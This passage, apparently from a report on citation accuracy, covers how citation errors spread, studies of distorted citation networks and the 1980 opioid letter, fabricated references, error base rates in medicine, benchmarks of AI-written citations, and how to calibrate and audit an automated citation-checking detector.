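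A detector compares a claim only with the source it cites, so it can miss mistakes that spread from one paper to the next. If everyone who repeats a finding has an independent 10% chance of distorting it, the claim is wrong 19% of the time after two repetitions and 27% after three. The detector can catch a distortion that the last author introduced, but if the cited review already contains the distortion, the claim will appear to be supported.

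In their introduction, Sarol and colleagues mistakenly cite Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) for showing how speculative claims became accepted facts in Alzheimer's disease research. Greenberg studied a muscle disease, which is connected with Alzheimer's by a protein that people with either disease may have. If another author repeated this description of Greenberg's finding and cited Sarol and colleagues for it, a detector would find that the cited text supports the mistaken claim.

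The separate check here is whether the evidence passage cites another source. If it does, the checker opens that source and compares the claim with it, repeating this until it reaches a paper with data. A program can easily find the citation marker, but it also has to decide whether the marker belongs to the finding or to something else in the sentence.

In *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"*, a reviewer describes a study that followed citations for claims about how often physicians die by suicide. The researchers could not identify a single primary source. Each citation trail ended in a claim without a citation, a paper that did not appear to make the claim, or a document they could not open.

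### One marker for several sources

Clusters of references cause a different problem, because it is often unclear which source should support which claim. Sarol and colleagues label the unclear cases ETIQUETTE, which they class as a minor error. Their software replaced each cluster with a special token to distinguish it from a single reference, but no model can recover which source the author intended for each claim.

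Suppose an author cites references 2 to 5 for the sentence "Drug X was associated with fewer night wakings in adults and in children". References 2 and 3 each report the finding in adults, reference 4 reports it in children, and reference 5 is about dust mites. If the detector compares each source with the whole sentence, all four fail. If it combines the sources, the sentence passes and the irrelevant citation to reference 5 goes undetected.

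The precision measure in ALCE, the benchmark for citations in AI-written answers, removes one source at a time. This identifies reference 5 as irrelevant, but also references 2 and 3, because neither supports the whole sentence alone and the sentence is still supported when either one is removed. Authors often cite several studies because the studies agree, so the measure would penalise a good practice.

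A better check is a grid with the parts of the claim in the rows and the sources in the columns:

| Part of the claim | Ref. 2 | Ref. 3 | Ref. 4 | Ref. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer night wakings in adults | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fewer night wakings in children | No | No | Yes | No |

In a grid with a row for each part of a claim and a column for each cited source, an empty row shows an unsupported part, and an empty column suggests padding or a wrong reference number. But the grid can't show what the author meant to cite. Only the author can settle that, by moving each citation marker to the words it supports.

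### Greenberg's citation network

Researchers in a field could mislead readers by citing only one side, even if every citation were accurate and first-hand. Greenberg, a neurologist, studied this for the claim that the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis produce β amyloid, a protein that also accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it.

He searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and went through 766 papers for statements about the claim. He found such statements in 242 papers, which cited sources for them 675 times. He marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and each paper by type, such as a study with data on the claim, a review or an animal experiment. A second investigator validated the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers.

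Ten of the papers had data on whether the molecules are abnormally present in patients' muscle. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and the other six weakened or refuted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the rest. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, about 50 each, compared with about two for each critical paper.

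Some authors may not have known of the critical papers, since no review mentioned them. That can't explain why the laboratory behind the supportive papers never cited its own published evidence that β amyloid occurs in other inflammatory muscle diseases. The laboratory made 104 citations about β amyloid to other papers with data.

Reviews then multiplied the supportive citations. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains of citations that lead from one paper to another. If a review cites three studies and ten later papers cite the review, those 13 citations create 30 paths from a later paper through the review to a study. Of the 220,553 supportive paths in the network, 95% ran through four reviews by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive paths grew 777-fold and supportive citations sevenfold. The growth in citations is the better guide to how much support grew, because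 paths multiply with every new layer of papers.

Greenberg also simulated a network in which authors cited the critical findings whenever they made the claim. Five of the six neglected papers became "authorities", meaning papers that a search-engine-style algorithm ranks as central. Some rise in rank was to be expected, because the algorithm ranks papers by their citations and the simulation gave these papers more of them.

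He named several kinds of distortion, and a detector that compares pairs of texts could catch some of them:

| Distortion | What the citing authors did | Can a comparison with the source show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Citation transmutation | Turned a hypothesis into a fact | Yes, if the detector notices the lost hedge |
| Citation diversion | Changed the meaning of a finding | Yes, if it finds the right passage |
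| Dead end citation | Cited a paper with nothing on the claim | Yes |
| Back door invention | Presented conference abstracts as full papers | No, because the abstract may entail the claim |
| Title invention | Put "experimental results" in a title without reporting the experiment | No, unless it also compares the title with the paper |
| Citation bias | Left out papers with contrary data | No |
| Amplification | Cited papers that have no data of their own | No, if those papers repeat the claim |

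In one transmutation, a paper had suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease, and later authors cited it for the statement that the deposits come before other damage. To catch this, a detector would need to treat "may" as important. It could still miss the change if authors made it gradually. In a successful grant proposal, the applicants stated as fact that a related protein accumulates early. They cited one paper that called this a hypothesis and another that called it likely and cited the first as support.

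In one of the diversions, three later papers cited a study of five patients as confirmation of the claim. The researchers had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of the patients, and only a "few fibres" with it in the other two. Greenberg concedes that whether such data confirm the claim may be open to interpretation, so human auditors would also find this case difficult.

To detect back door invention, a checker has to look at the publication record, which shows whether a source is a paper or an abstract. Detecting citation bias requires a search for the claim itself, because a reference list doesn't show what its author left out. The checker has to collect the papers with data on the claim, including the negative ones, and compare how often authors cite each. To detect amplification, the checker also has to mark which papers contain data and trace the citation paths between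 papers. Software can count the paths, but Greenberg had to read the papers to decide which ones had data. *Micropublications* proposes a way for authors to record each claim with links to its supporting statements, data and methods, so that researchers would not have to rebuild the citation network for every question.

Greenberg studied one claim, but others have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of studies on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Authors who believed in the operation cited each other heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness received two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports a weaker bias in research on that chemical, which is used in plastics. Publications that found harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as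 those that did not. Unequal citation is not always bias, because better studies deserve more attention. The checker therefore also has to judge the quality of the neglected papers.

### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction. They concluded that, despite widespread use of narcotics in hospitals, "development of addiction is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction".

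In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), Leung, Macdonald and colleagues found 608 articles that cited the letter. Two reviewers independently assessed how each article portrayed it. Of these articles, 439 (72.2%) used it to support the claim that opioid treatment rarely leads to addiction, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. Some made much stronger claims, such as one quoted by CBS News that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

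The 80.8% is not an error rate, because an author could criticise the letter, or cite it for something else, without mentioning that its patients were in hospital. But the omission matters a great deal when the claim is about people who take opioids at home for chronic pain.

A comparison of claim and source could catch this over-generalisation, but it would have to use more than the closest sentence. The conclusion says "medical patients", which seems to support a claim about patients in general. To reject the claim, a detector would need to know several things:

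- The patients were in hospital. The letter says so, but a search that returns only half of the final sentence could miss it.
- The letter doesn't say how long patients took the drugs, so it can't support a claim about long-term treatment.
- The researchers counted documented cases in their files. The letter doesn't mention any follow-up after patients left hospital, when addiction might have become apparent.
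- Length of treatment and follow-up affect the risk of addiction, or at least the chance of detecting it. This is medical knowledge that the letter does not supply.

Comparing a single citing claim with the letter could not show how influential the letter had become. Eleven other letters that the journal published around the same time received a median of 11 citations. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about addiction. Their citation count cannot test that belief, but it shows a sizeable increase after the opioid OxyContin came on the market in 1995. The journal has since published an editor's note about the letter, and a checker would find the note only by looking up the letter's current record.

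### Retracted and weak sources

A retracted article still entails the same claims as before. If the detector works from a saved copy, it will miss the retraction. Sarol and colleagues note that authors continue to cite retracted work.

The separate check is to look the source up. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) links to the site's database of retractions. Crossref, an organisation that registers identifiers for papers, hosts a public copy. The site also has a checker for hijacked journals, which are fraudulent copies of real ones. The lookup should compare the citation date with the retraction date, because an author who cited an article before its retraction may have done nothing wrong. Authors can also legitimately cite a retracted paper to discuss its retraction, so the groundedness checker still has to read the citing sentence.

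A detector that scores only entailment gives a claim the same score whether its source is a careful trial or a poor one. Suppose an article reports an association between drug X and an outcome, but the study had no control group. The article still supports a claim that only reports the association. The problem begins when another author uses the association as a reason to prescribe the drug. No database lists all the weak studies, so finding the weakness requires appraising the study's methods, including how the researchers chose patients and whether anything else could explain the result.

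### Claims with no citation

Citation audits start from citations, so they never sample claims that need a citation but lack one. Baethge and Jergas report that none of the 46 medical audits they pooled measured this error, which they consider harder to investigate. Partly for this reason, they think the error rate they found is probably too low.

A detector that starts from citation markers will also miss statements that need a citation but have none. Finding them takes a separate check that lists every factual statement in the paper and identifies what supports it, which may be a citation, the paper's own data or common knowledge. ALCE comes close to this for AI-written answers, since it gives a statement with no citation a recall of zero. That rule would be too strict for a scientific paper, because authors don't need a source for their own results. A checker would also have to decide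 what counts as common knowledge in the field, and specialists could easily disagree about that.

### References that do not exist

A detector cannot compare a claim with a paper that does not exist. It may report that it could not obtain the source, as it would for a paper behind a paywall. If the invented reference includes a real paper's identifier, the detector may open that paper and flag a quotation error instead. A check that the cited paper exists therefore has to come before the comparison.

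Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, ran this check on nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They proceeded as follows:

1. Extract the references and keep those with a PubMed identifier, which left 97.1 million of 125.6 million.
2. Compare each reference with the record that its identifier points to.
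3. Use pattern matching and a language model to remove mismatches caused by formatting or abbreviated titles.
4. Search for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and call a reference fabricated if none of them has it.

Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 among papers published in 2026 up to 18 February. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a paper on a surgical technique in which 60% of the 30 references checked were invented. Each invented reference fit the paper's narrow subject and was attributed to real urologists.

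Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and found that the method had a precision of 91%. Topaz and colleagues did not measure recall. They probably missed many fabrications because they excluded references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented paper has no identifier of its own. The audit also can't show who or what invented a reference. Language models are an obvious possibility, but the letter also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

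Yin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, applied a broader method to 111 million references from four collections of papers. They took the rate of titles that no database could match and subtracted the rate from before language models were widely used. They estimate that there were 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, give the estimated rate for PubMed Central, the collection that Topaz and colleagues also used, as 0.27%. The *Lancet* figures for the end of 2025 amount to about 0.013% of the references checked, roughly a twentieth of that rate. The *Lancet* figure is probably closer to a minimum, while the higher one could include real works that the databases lack.

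Badalova and Mayr also tested five tools that look up references, using 33 faulty and 71 sound references from three documents. The faulty ones included both real papers cited with wrong details and references that nobody could verify.

| Tool | Faulty references flagged, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
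| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools missed few faulty references when they flagged about half of the sound ones. Badalova and Mayr attribute this to errors in reading references from PDFs, gaps in the databases and incomplete records. Lookups can do better, as in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where a system combining web search with searches of scholarly records caught 444 of 467 faulty references from real manuscripts and flagged 149 of 2,889 sound ones (5%). Testing on real manuscripts made a large difference for GPT-5.2, which flagged 48% of their sound references but none of the 3,586 in a test set built from clean records.

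Newer language models invent fewer references, though how many depends on the task. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that recent models rarely made any up. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search, and the five released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their answers. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose from a list of real records, and at most 1.2% of their citations on average pointed to something not on the list. Giving models a list of real papers therefore prevents most invented references, but the paper a model chooses may still not support the claim.

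Journals have begun to check whether cited references exist. Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told Lin (2026), of the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*, that automated screening at submission can identify references that cannot be confirmed in databases, though the tools sometimes miss realistic fakes. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the published papers his team flagged remained uncorrected, so checking a retraction database would miss nearly all of them.

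## How often citations fail, and what a flag is worth

A flag is more likely to be right where more citations are wrong, so the same detector can be useful on a carelessly referenced paper but a nuisance on a careful one. To judge how far to trust a flag, a reader needs the base rate, which is the share of all citations that are wrong, flagged or not.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

The best estimate for medicine comes from Baethge and Jergas, who pooled 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. The studies were published between 1985 and 2024 and came from 14 countries.

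| Type of error | Studies | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary quotation | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

The last three rates add up to more than 16.9% because each comes from a different set of studies, and some auditors count secondary quotations as minor errors.

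The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average error rate, while the prediction interval shows where the true rate would probably fall in another set of medical papers. An editor setting up a check for one journal needs the prediction interval, which is discouragingly wide. It runs from one wrong citation in 20 to nearly one in two.

Baethge and Jergas found little that would help the editor narrow this down. Total error rates did not differ significantly between surgical and non-surgical fields, although minor errors were rarer in surgery (5.0% against 13.0%). Journals with a higher impact factor had slightly fewer errors, but the correlation was only −0.25. Audit quality made no clear difference either.

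### Errors per quotation and errors per reference

Some of the spread comes from how auditors calculate the error rate. Many pick references from the reference list, check each place they are cited, and divide the number of errors by the number of references. If 100 references are cited 156 times and 20 of those quotations are wrong, this method gives 20 errors per 100 references, although only 12.8% of the quotations are wrong.

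For 22 of the studies, Baethge and Jergas could find only the number of references, so they estimated the number of quotations by multiplying by 1.56, the average number of quotations per reference in studies that reported both. These 22 studies had a pooled error rate of 12.7% after the correction, compared with 21.5% for the 24 studies that didn't need it.

Baethge and Jergas take this gap as a sign that their approach is conservative, but it may be too conservative. Without the correction, the 12.7% would be about 20%, close to the rate in the other 24 studies. We would expect this if many of the 22 auditors had judged only one quotation per reference, because the number of references would then already be the right denominator. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, but the true average could well be a few points above 16.9%.

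Mogull had made a similar correction in 2017. The 15 audits in the main analysis found 804 errors among 3,337 references, or 24.1 per 100 references. Four of the audits counted both references and quotations, with an average of 1.66 quotations per reference. Using that ratio, Mogull estimated that the 15 audits covered 5,535 quotations, which lowered the error rate to 14.5%. This figure leaves out second-hand citations wherever Mogull could separate them. About 65% of the errors were major, so roughly 9% of all quotations had a major error, close to the 8.0% in the later meta-analysis.

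Mogull's correction may be wrong for one ophthalmology audit. The auditors reported the result for the first place each reference was cited, and found 50 errors for 200 references. If they judged only those 200 quotations, the error rate was 25%, and Mogull's corrected figure of 15.1% is too low. In four other audits, the auditors reported only the most serious error for each reference. Mogull thinks this may have made the overall estimate slightly too high, but it could also have made it too low, because any other wrong quotations of the same reference went uncounted.

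The choice of denominator also explains why the reported error rate fell from 25.4% in Jergas and Baethge's 2015 meta-analysis to the later 16.9%. When they recalculated the 2015 data with the new correction, they got 17.0%.

Baethge and Jergas also tested directly for a trend over time and found none, but the test was not very sensitive. Its confidence interval ranges from a fall of about a quarter in the odds of an error per decade to a rise of about a fifth. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, and Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last largely unaffected by AI.

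### Other fields and the cited authors' own verdicts

Rates outside medicine fall in much the same range. Smith and Cumberledge found an error rate of 25% in general science journals, but they graded about half of those citations "impossible to substantiate." Cumberledge later took part in a study of history journals, and The College Fix's *1 in 4 citations in leading history journals are inaccurate* reports a similar rate there.

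Wakeling and colleagues list many more audits. Homeier and colleagues found errors in 6.6% of 1,082 citations in orthopaedic sports medicine, while Baethge found them in 40% of citations in a psychiatric sample. Pavlovic and colleagues consulted the cited articles' first authors whenever three team members suspected an error, and reported an error rate of 9.2%. The error rate for citations of a single paper can also differ greatly from the rate in its field. Stang and colleagues examined indirect quotations of a commentary that criticised a scale for rating studies, and found that 98% presented the commentary as supporting the scale.

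These numbers are hard to compare because the auditors had different standards. The survey by Wakeling and colleagues shows how much that matters, since the same 2,648 authors answered several questions about how someone had cited them. On whether their article supported the statement, they answered:

| Verdict of the cited author | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully supports the statement | 62.4% |
| Partially supports it | 29.5% |
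| Is unrelated to it | 6.5% |
| Contradicts it | 1.6% |

In a separate question, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate, and Wakeling and colleagues use this as their error rate. Counting only unrelated and contradicting citations would give 8.1%, almost the same as the pooled rate of major errors in medicine. Requiring full support would give 37.6%, close to the 39.2% that Sarol and colleagues found with their detailed labels. The definition of an error can therefore change the base rate more than fourfold for the same citations.

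Many cited authors tolerate some loss of detail. Of those who thought the citing paper had oversimplified their work, 43.7% still called the citation appropriate. One wrote that the citing authors had presented a strong correlation as causation, but called the citation accurate and only "slightly too far". An auditor thinking of the causal claim about drug X would probably judge it more harshly.

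The error rates by discipline ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but only 98 engineers replied and the differences were not statistically significant. Wakeling and colleagues conclude that earlier audits probably differ because of their methods, not their fields. The survey's answers fit that conclusion, but only about 2% of its 127,928 invitations got a reply. Wakeling and colleagues blame spam filters for much of the low response rate, but authors with a grievance may also have been more willing to answer.

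The purpose of a citation made more difference than the discipline. Authors called 83.2% of citations of a central element of their article appropriate, but only 38.7% of citations of a background element. A checker with limited time might therefore start with citations that use an article for something other than its main finding.

### Citations written by AI systems

AI systems have no single base rate of citation failure either, and published rates depend heavily on the task. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) repeats two results from the 2025 SourceCheckup study of medical answers. Between 50% and 90% of the models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported even when it could search the web. The first range is higher partly because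 one unsupported statement fails a whole response.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but an LLM judge found support for only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page could easily assume the claim is sound.

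More searching made citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on search tool calls from 2 to 150 for two models. The share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the sources were still on topic. The researchers think models confuse facts when combining too many pages, but they did not test that explanation separately.

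The method may also overcount errors. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation, though the writer may have meant it only for the last one. The judge also marks every uncertain case as a failure.

Other benchmarks give better results. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Du and colleagues found in 2025 that the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from Du's benchmark, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The two studies also differed in their models, amount of searching and judges.

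*OpenBioRQ* (2026), which covers biomedical research questions, reports an audit of 4,649 citations to papers that exist. One LLM judge rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partially supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. The citation error rate is therefore 15.9% if partial support is acceptable and 62.6% if it counts as an error. A second judge rated 10.6% as not supporting the claim. Both judges read only the title and abstract, so some claims rated as partially supported or unsupported may have had full support elsewhere in the paper.

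Models do much better when they only have to copy. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume and asked for a supporting quotation from each article. A script then searched the articles for the exact words, ignoring differences in spacing and hyphenation. All 100 quotations from OpenAI's Codex and all 101 from Anthropic's Claude Code were exact. Google's NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101 and often gave the wrong page.

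However, tools that quoted accurately could still misjudge what they quoted. When classifying whether each article discussed the weather pattern in depth or only mentioned it in passing, they labeled between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. A review based on those labels would greatly overstate how much had been written about the subject.

None of these figures can serve as a general base rate for AI-written text, but they suggest that a long report from a research agent is likely to contain more unsupported claims than an average medical paper.

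### From the base rate to the value of a flag

Suppose an editor checks 1,000 citations and, as in the average medical audit, 80 contain major errors. Verma's legal test provides recall and false positive rates for two models that can be applied to this example. For wrong pages in court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 36.5% and a false positive rate of 4.1%. GPT-4o had a recall of 60.6% and a false positive rate of 34.9%.

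| Result for 1,000 citations | Claude Opus 4.6's rates | GPT-4o's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors flagged, of 80 | 29 | 48 |
| Other citations flagged, of 920 | 38 | 321 |
| Precision | 44% | 13% |
| Major errors missed | 51 | 32 |
| Share of unflagged citations with a major error | 5.4% | 5.0% |

(The percentages come from the unrounded counts.)

With the first set of rates, nearly half of the flagged citations contain a major error. With the second, the editor has to read about eight flagged citations to find one major error. The second detector finds 19 more errors, but it also raises 283 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra error it finds.

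Passing either detector lowers the chance that a citation contains a major error only from 8% to just over 5%. GPT-4o's higher recall hardly helps because GPT-4o also flags hundreds of sound citations, which leaves fewer of them among the citations that pass.

This is only an illustration, and recall on a real mixture of errors could be higher, because major errors in scientific papers include citations to unrelated sources, which models nearly always catch. Some of the false alarms would also be useful. At the average rate, about 78 of the 920 other citations would contain minor errors, and an author might want to know about them.

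There is a quick way to repeat the calculation for another base rate. A flag multiplies the odds that a citation is wrong by

recall / false positive rate

For Claude Opus 4.6 this ratio is 8.9, and for GPT-4o it is 1.7. With 80 errors and 920 other citations, the odds before the check are 80 to 920, or 0.087. Multiplying by 8.9 gives 0.77, which corresponds to a probability of 44%. The next table applies the same two ratios to other base rates:

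| Citations that are wrong | Precision with Claude Opus 4.6's rates | Precision with GPT-4o's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 3% |
| 8% | 44% | 13% |
| 26% | 76% | 38% |
| 50% | 90% | 63% |

The first and third rows are the ends of the prediction interval for major errors in medicine. Across that range, a flag from the same detector could be right anywhere from one time in six to three times in four. The last row resembles an AI-written report in which half the claims lack support, or a test set that researchers deliberately balanced.

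Balanced test sets can make a poor detector look tolerable. To test whether models can recognise invalid references, *GhostCite* (2026) used 50 valid and 50 invalid entries. One model flagged all 50 invalid entries but also 44 of the valid ones, for a precision of 53%. In a list of 100 references with one invalid entry, the same rates would give one correct flag and about 87 false alarms.

### The share flagged is not the error rate

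People sometimes run a detector over a large collection of papers and report the share of citations it flags as the share that is wrong. This would be correct only if the misses and the false alarms happened to cancel out. The flags come from two groups:

flagged = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, so it is the share of sound citations that the detector passes. Solving for the true rate gives

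true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In their Peer Review Congress experiment, Sarol and colleagues flagged 981 of 2,898 citations, or 34%, with a procedure whose recall was 51%. They did not report its specificity, so we have to assume a value:

| Assumed specificity | Calculation | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0.04 / 0.21 | 19% |
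| 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.27 | 37% |
| 0.80 | 0.14 / 0.31 | 45% |

Assuming a specificity of 0.76 instead of 0.70 nearly doubles the estimated error rate. The procedure's accuracy of 69% gives some indication of the right value. If that figure is for a plain right-or-wrong verdict, and if 39% of the test citations were wrong, as in the whole corpus, specificity was about 0.80. The true error rate would then be about 45%, well above the 34% flagged. But recall is also uncertain, since it was measured on 220 errors and may have been different for the new citations.

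Sarol and colleagues say their preliminary results confirm that quotation errors are common. That may be true, but the fact that their procedure flagged 34% of citations is weak evidence for it. With a recall of 0.51 and a specificity of 0.76, the procedure would have flagged about 29% even if only 17% of the citations were wrong.

They also report that 98 of the 100 cited articles were cited incorrectly at least once. Each article had about 29 citations in the sample. If the procedure flagged 24% of sound citations at random, almost every article would receive at least one flag even if all its citations were sound.

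The same caution applies to AI-written citations. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their LLM judge's verdicts by hand but did not report its recall or specificity, so the share of claims it rejected may be higher or lower than the share that was unsupported.

To handle a version of this problem in their estimate of non-existent references, Yin and colleagues subtracted the rate at which references failed to match any database before language models. This treats the old rate as the false positive rate and assumes that the search catches nearly every invented reference. It works as long as ordinary matching failures have not become more or less common. No earlier period can serve as a similar baseline for quotation errors, because authors were misquoting sources long before language models existed.

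### Setting up a check

Someone setting up a check should choose the labels before the detector. Baethge and Jergas recommend recording major, minor and secondary errors, and allowing more than one error per quotation. A second column for what the citing author changed makes it possible to see later which distortions the detector misses. The instructions should also say whether a partly supported claim counts as an error, since that choice alone can multiply the error rate. Every place where a paper cites a source should be counted, so that the error rate has a clear denominator.

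Next, two people should independently label citations drawn at random from the papers the detector will check, without first seeing its verdicts. They should begin with a small batch, discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions before labelling the rest. It may help to read each cited paper before judging the citations to it, as Sarol and colleagues asked their annotators to do. The two people should keep a record of their first verdicts, because agreement reached after discussion can't show how clear the labels are.

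Measuring recall takes a larger sample than most people would expect. With a base rate of 8%, 300 citations contain about 24 major errors. If the detector catches 60% of them, its true recall could be from about 40% to 80%. Narrowing this to 10 points either way takes about 92 errors, or 1,150 citations. A small team will probably have to add planted errors to measure recall, but it should report those results separately because detectors often do better on planted errors than on natural ones. The team should still measure the false positive rate on the natural sample, which contains plenty of sound citations.

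The report on the detector should give recall for each type of error, with the counts. For rare types, "2 of 3 caught" is less misleading than "67%". A plain text search like the one Al Kalbani and colleagues used should check any exact quotations in the papers before the detector runs.

Once the detector is in use, someone also has to check a random sample of the citations it did not flag. People naturally review the flagged citations, which gives them the precision, but all the missed errors are among the unflagged ones. In the example with Claude Opus 4.6's rates, 933 citations are unflagged. If a person checked 200 of these and found 11 major errors, that would suggest about 51 missed errors in total, and a recall of 29 out of 80, or 36%. The number missed could be anywhere from about 30 to 90, but without this sample nobody would know whether the detector was missing five errors or 50.

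The same two samples give the error rate without any assumption about specificity:

true rate = share flagged × precision + share unflagged × error rate among the unflagged

The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. GPT-4o's rates produce about 15 more false alarms for each extra error found, so they are the better choice only if missing a major error is at least 15 times as bad as checking a sound citation. An author checking a draft might accept that many false alarms, because looking at a flagged sentence takes a few minutes and errors tend to stay in print. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, only 11.3% of authors had ever acted on an inappropriate citation of their work. A journal that emails authors about every flag should set a stricter threshold, since each false alarm accuses someone unfairly and takes up their time.

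Checking a flag can also be slow. Cumberledge told Times Higher Education about having to verify a claim whose only reference was a 1,000-page medical textbook, with no page number. Asking authors for page numbers would make both kinds of mistake quicker to sort out. Not every error deserves the same effort. In a psychiatric audit that Baethge and Jergas describe, 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to the citing paper's message, 74% were of intermediate importance and 5% were negligible.

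A person should review partially supported citations, because detectors represent partial support poorly and people differ over how much of it to tolerate. This could mean reviewing about 295 of every 1,000 citations, if the survey's results are typical. The reviewer can start with the claims that matter most to the paper's argument, and the detector can help by checking the parts of each claim separately.
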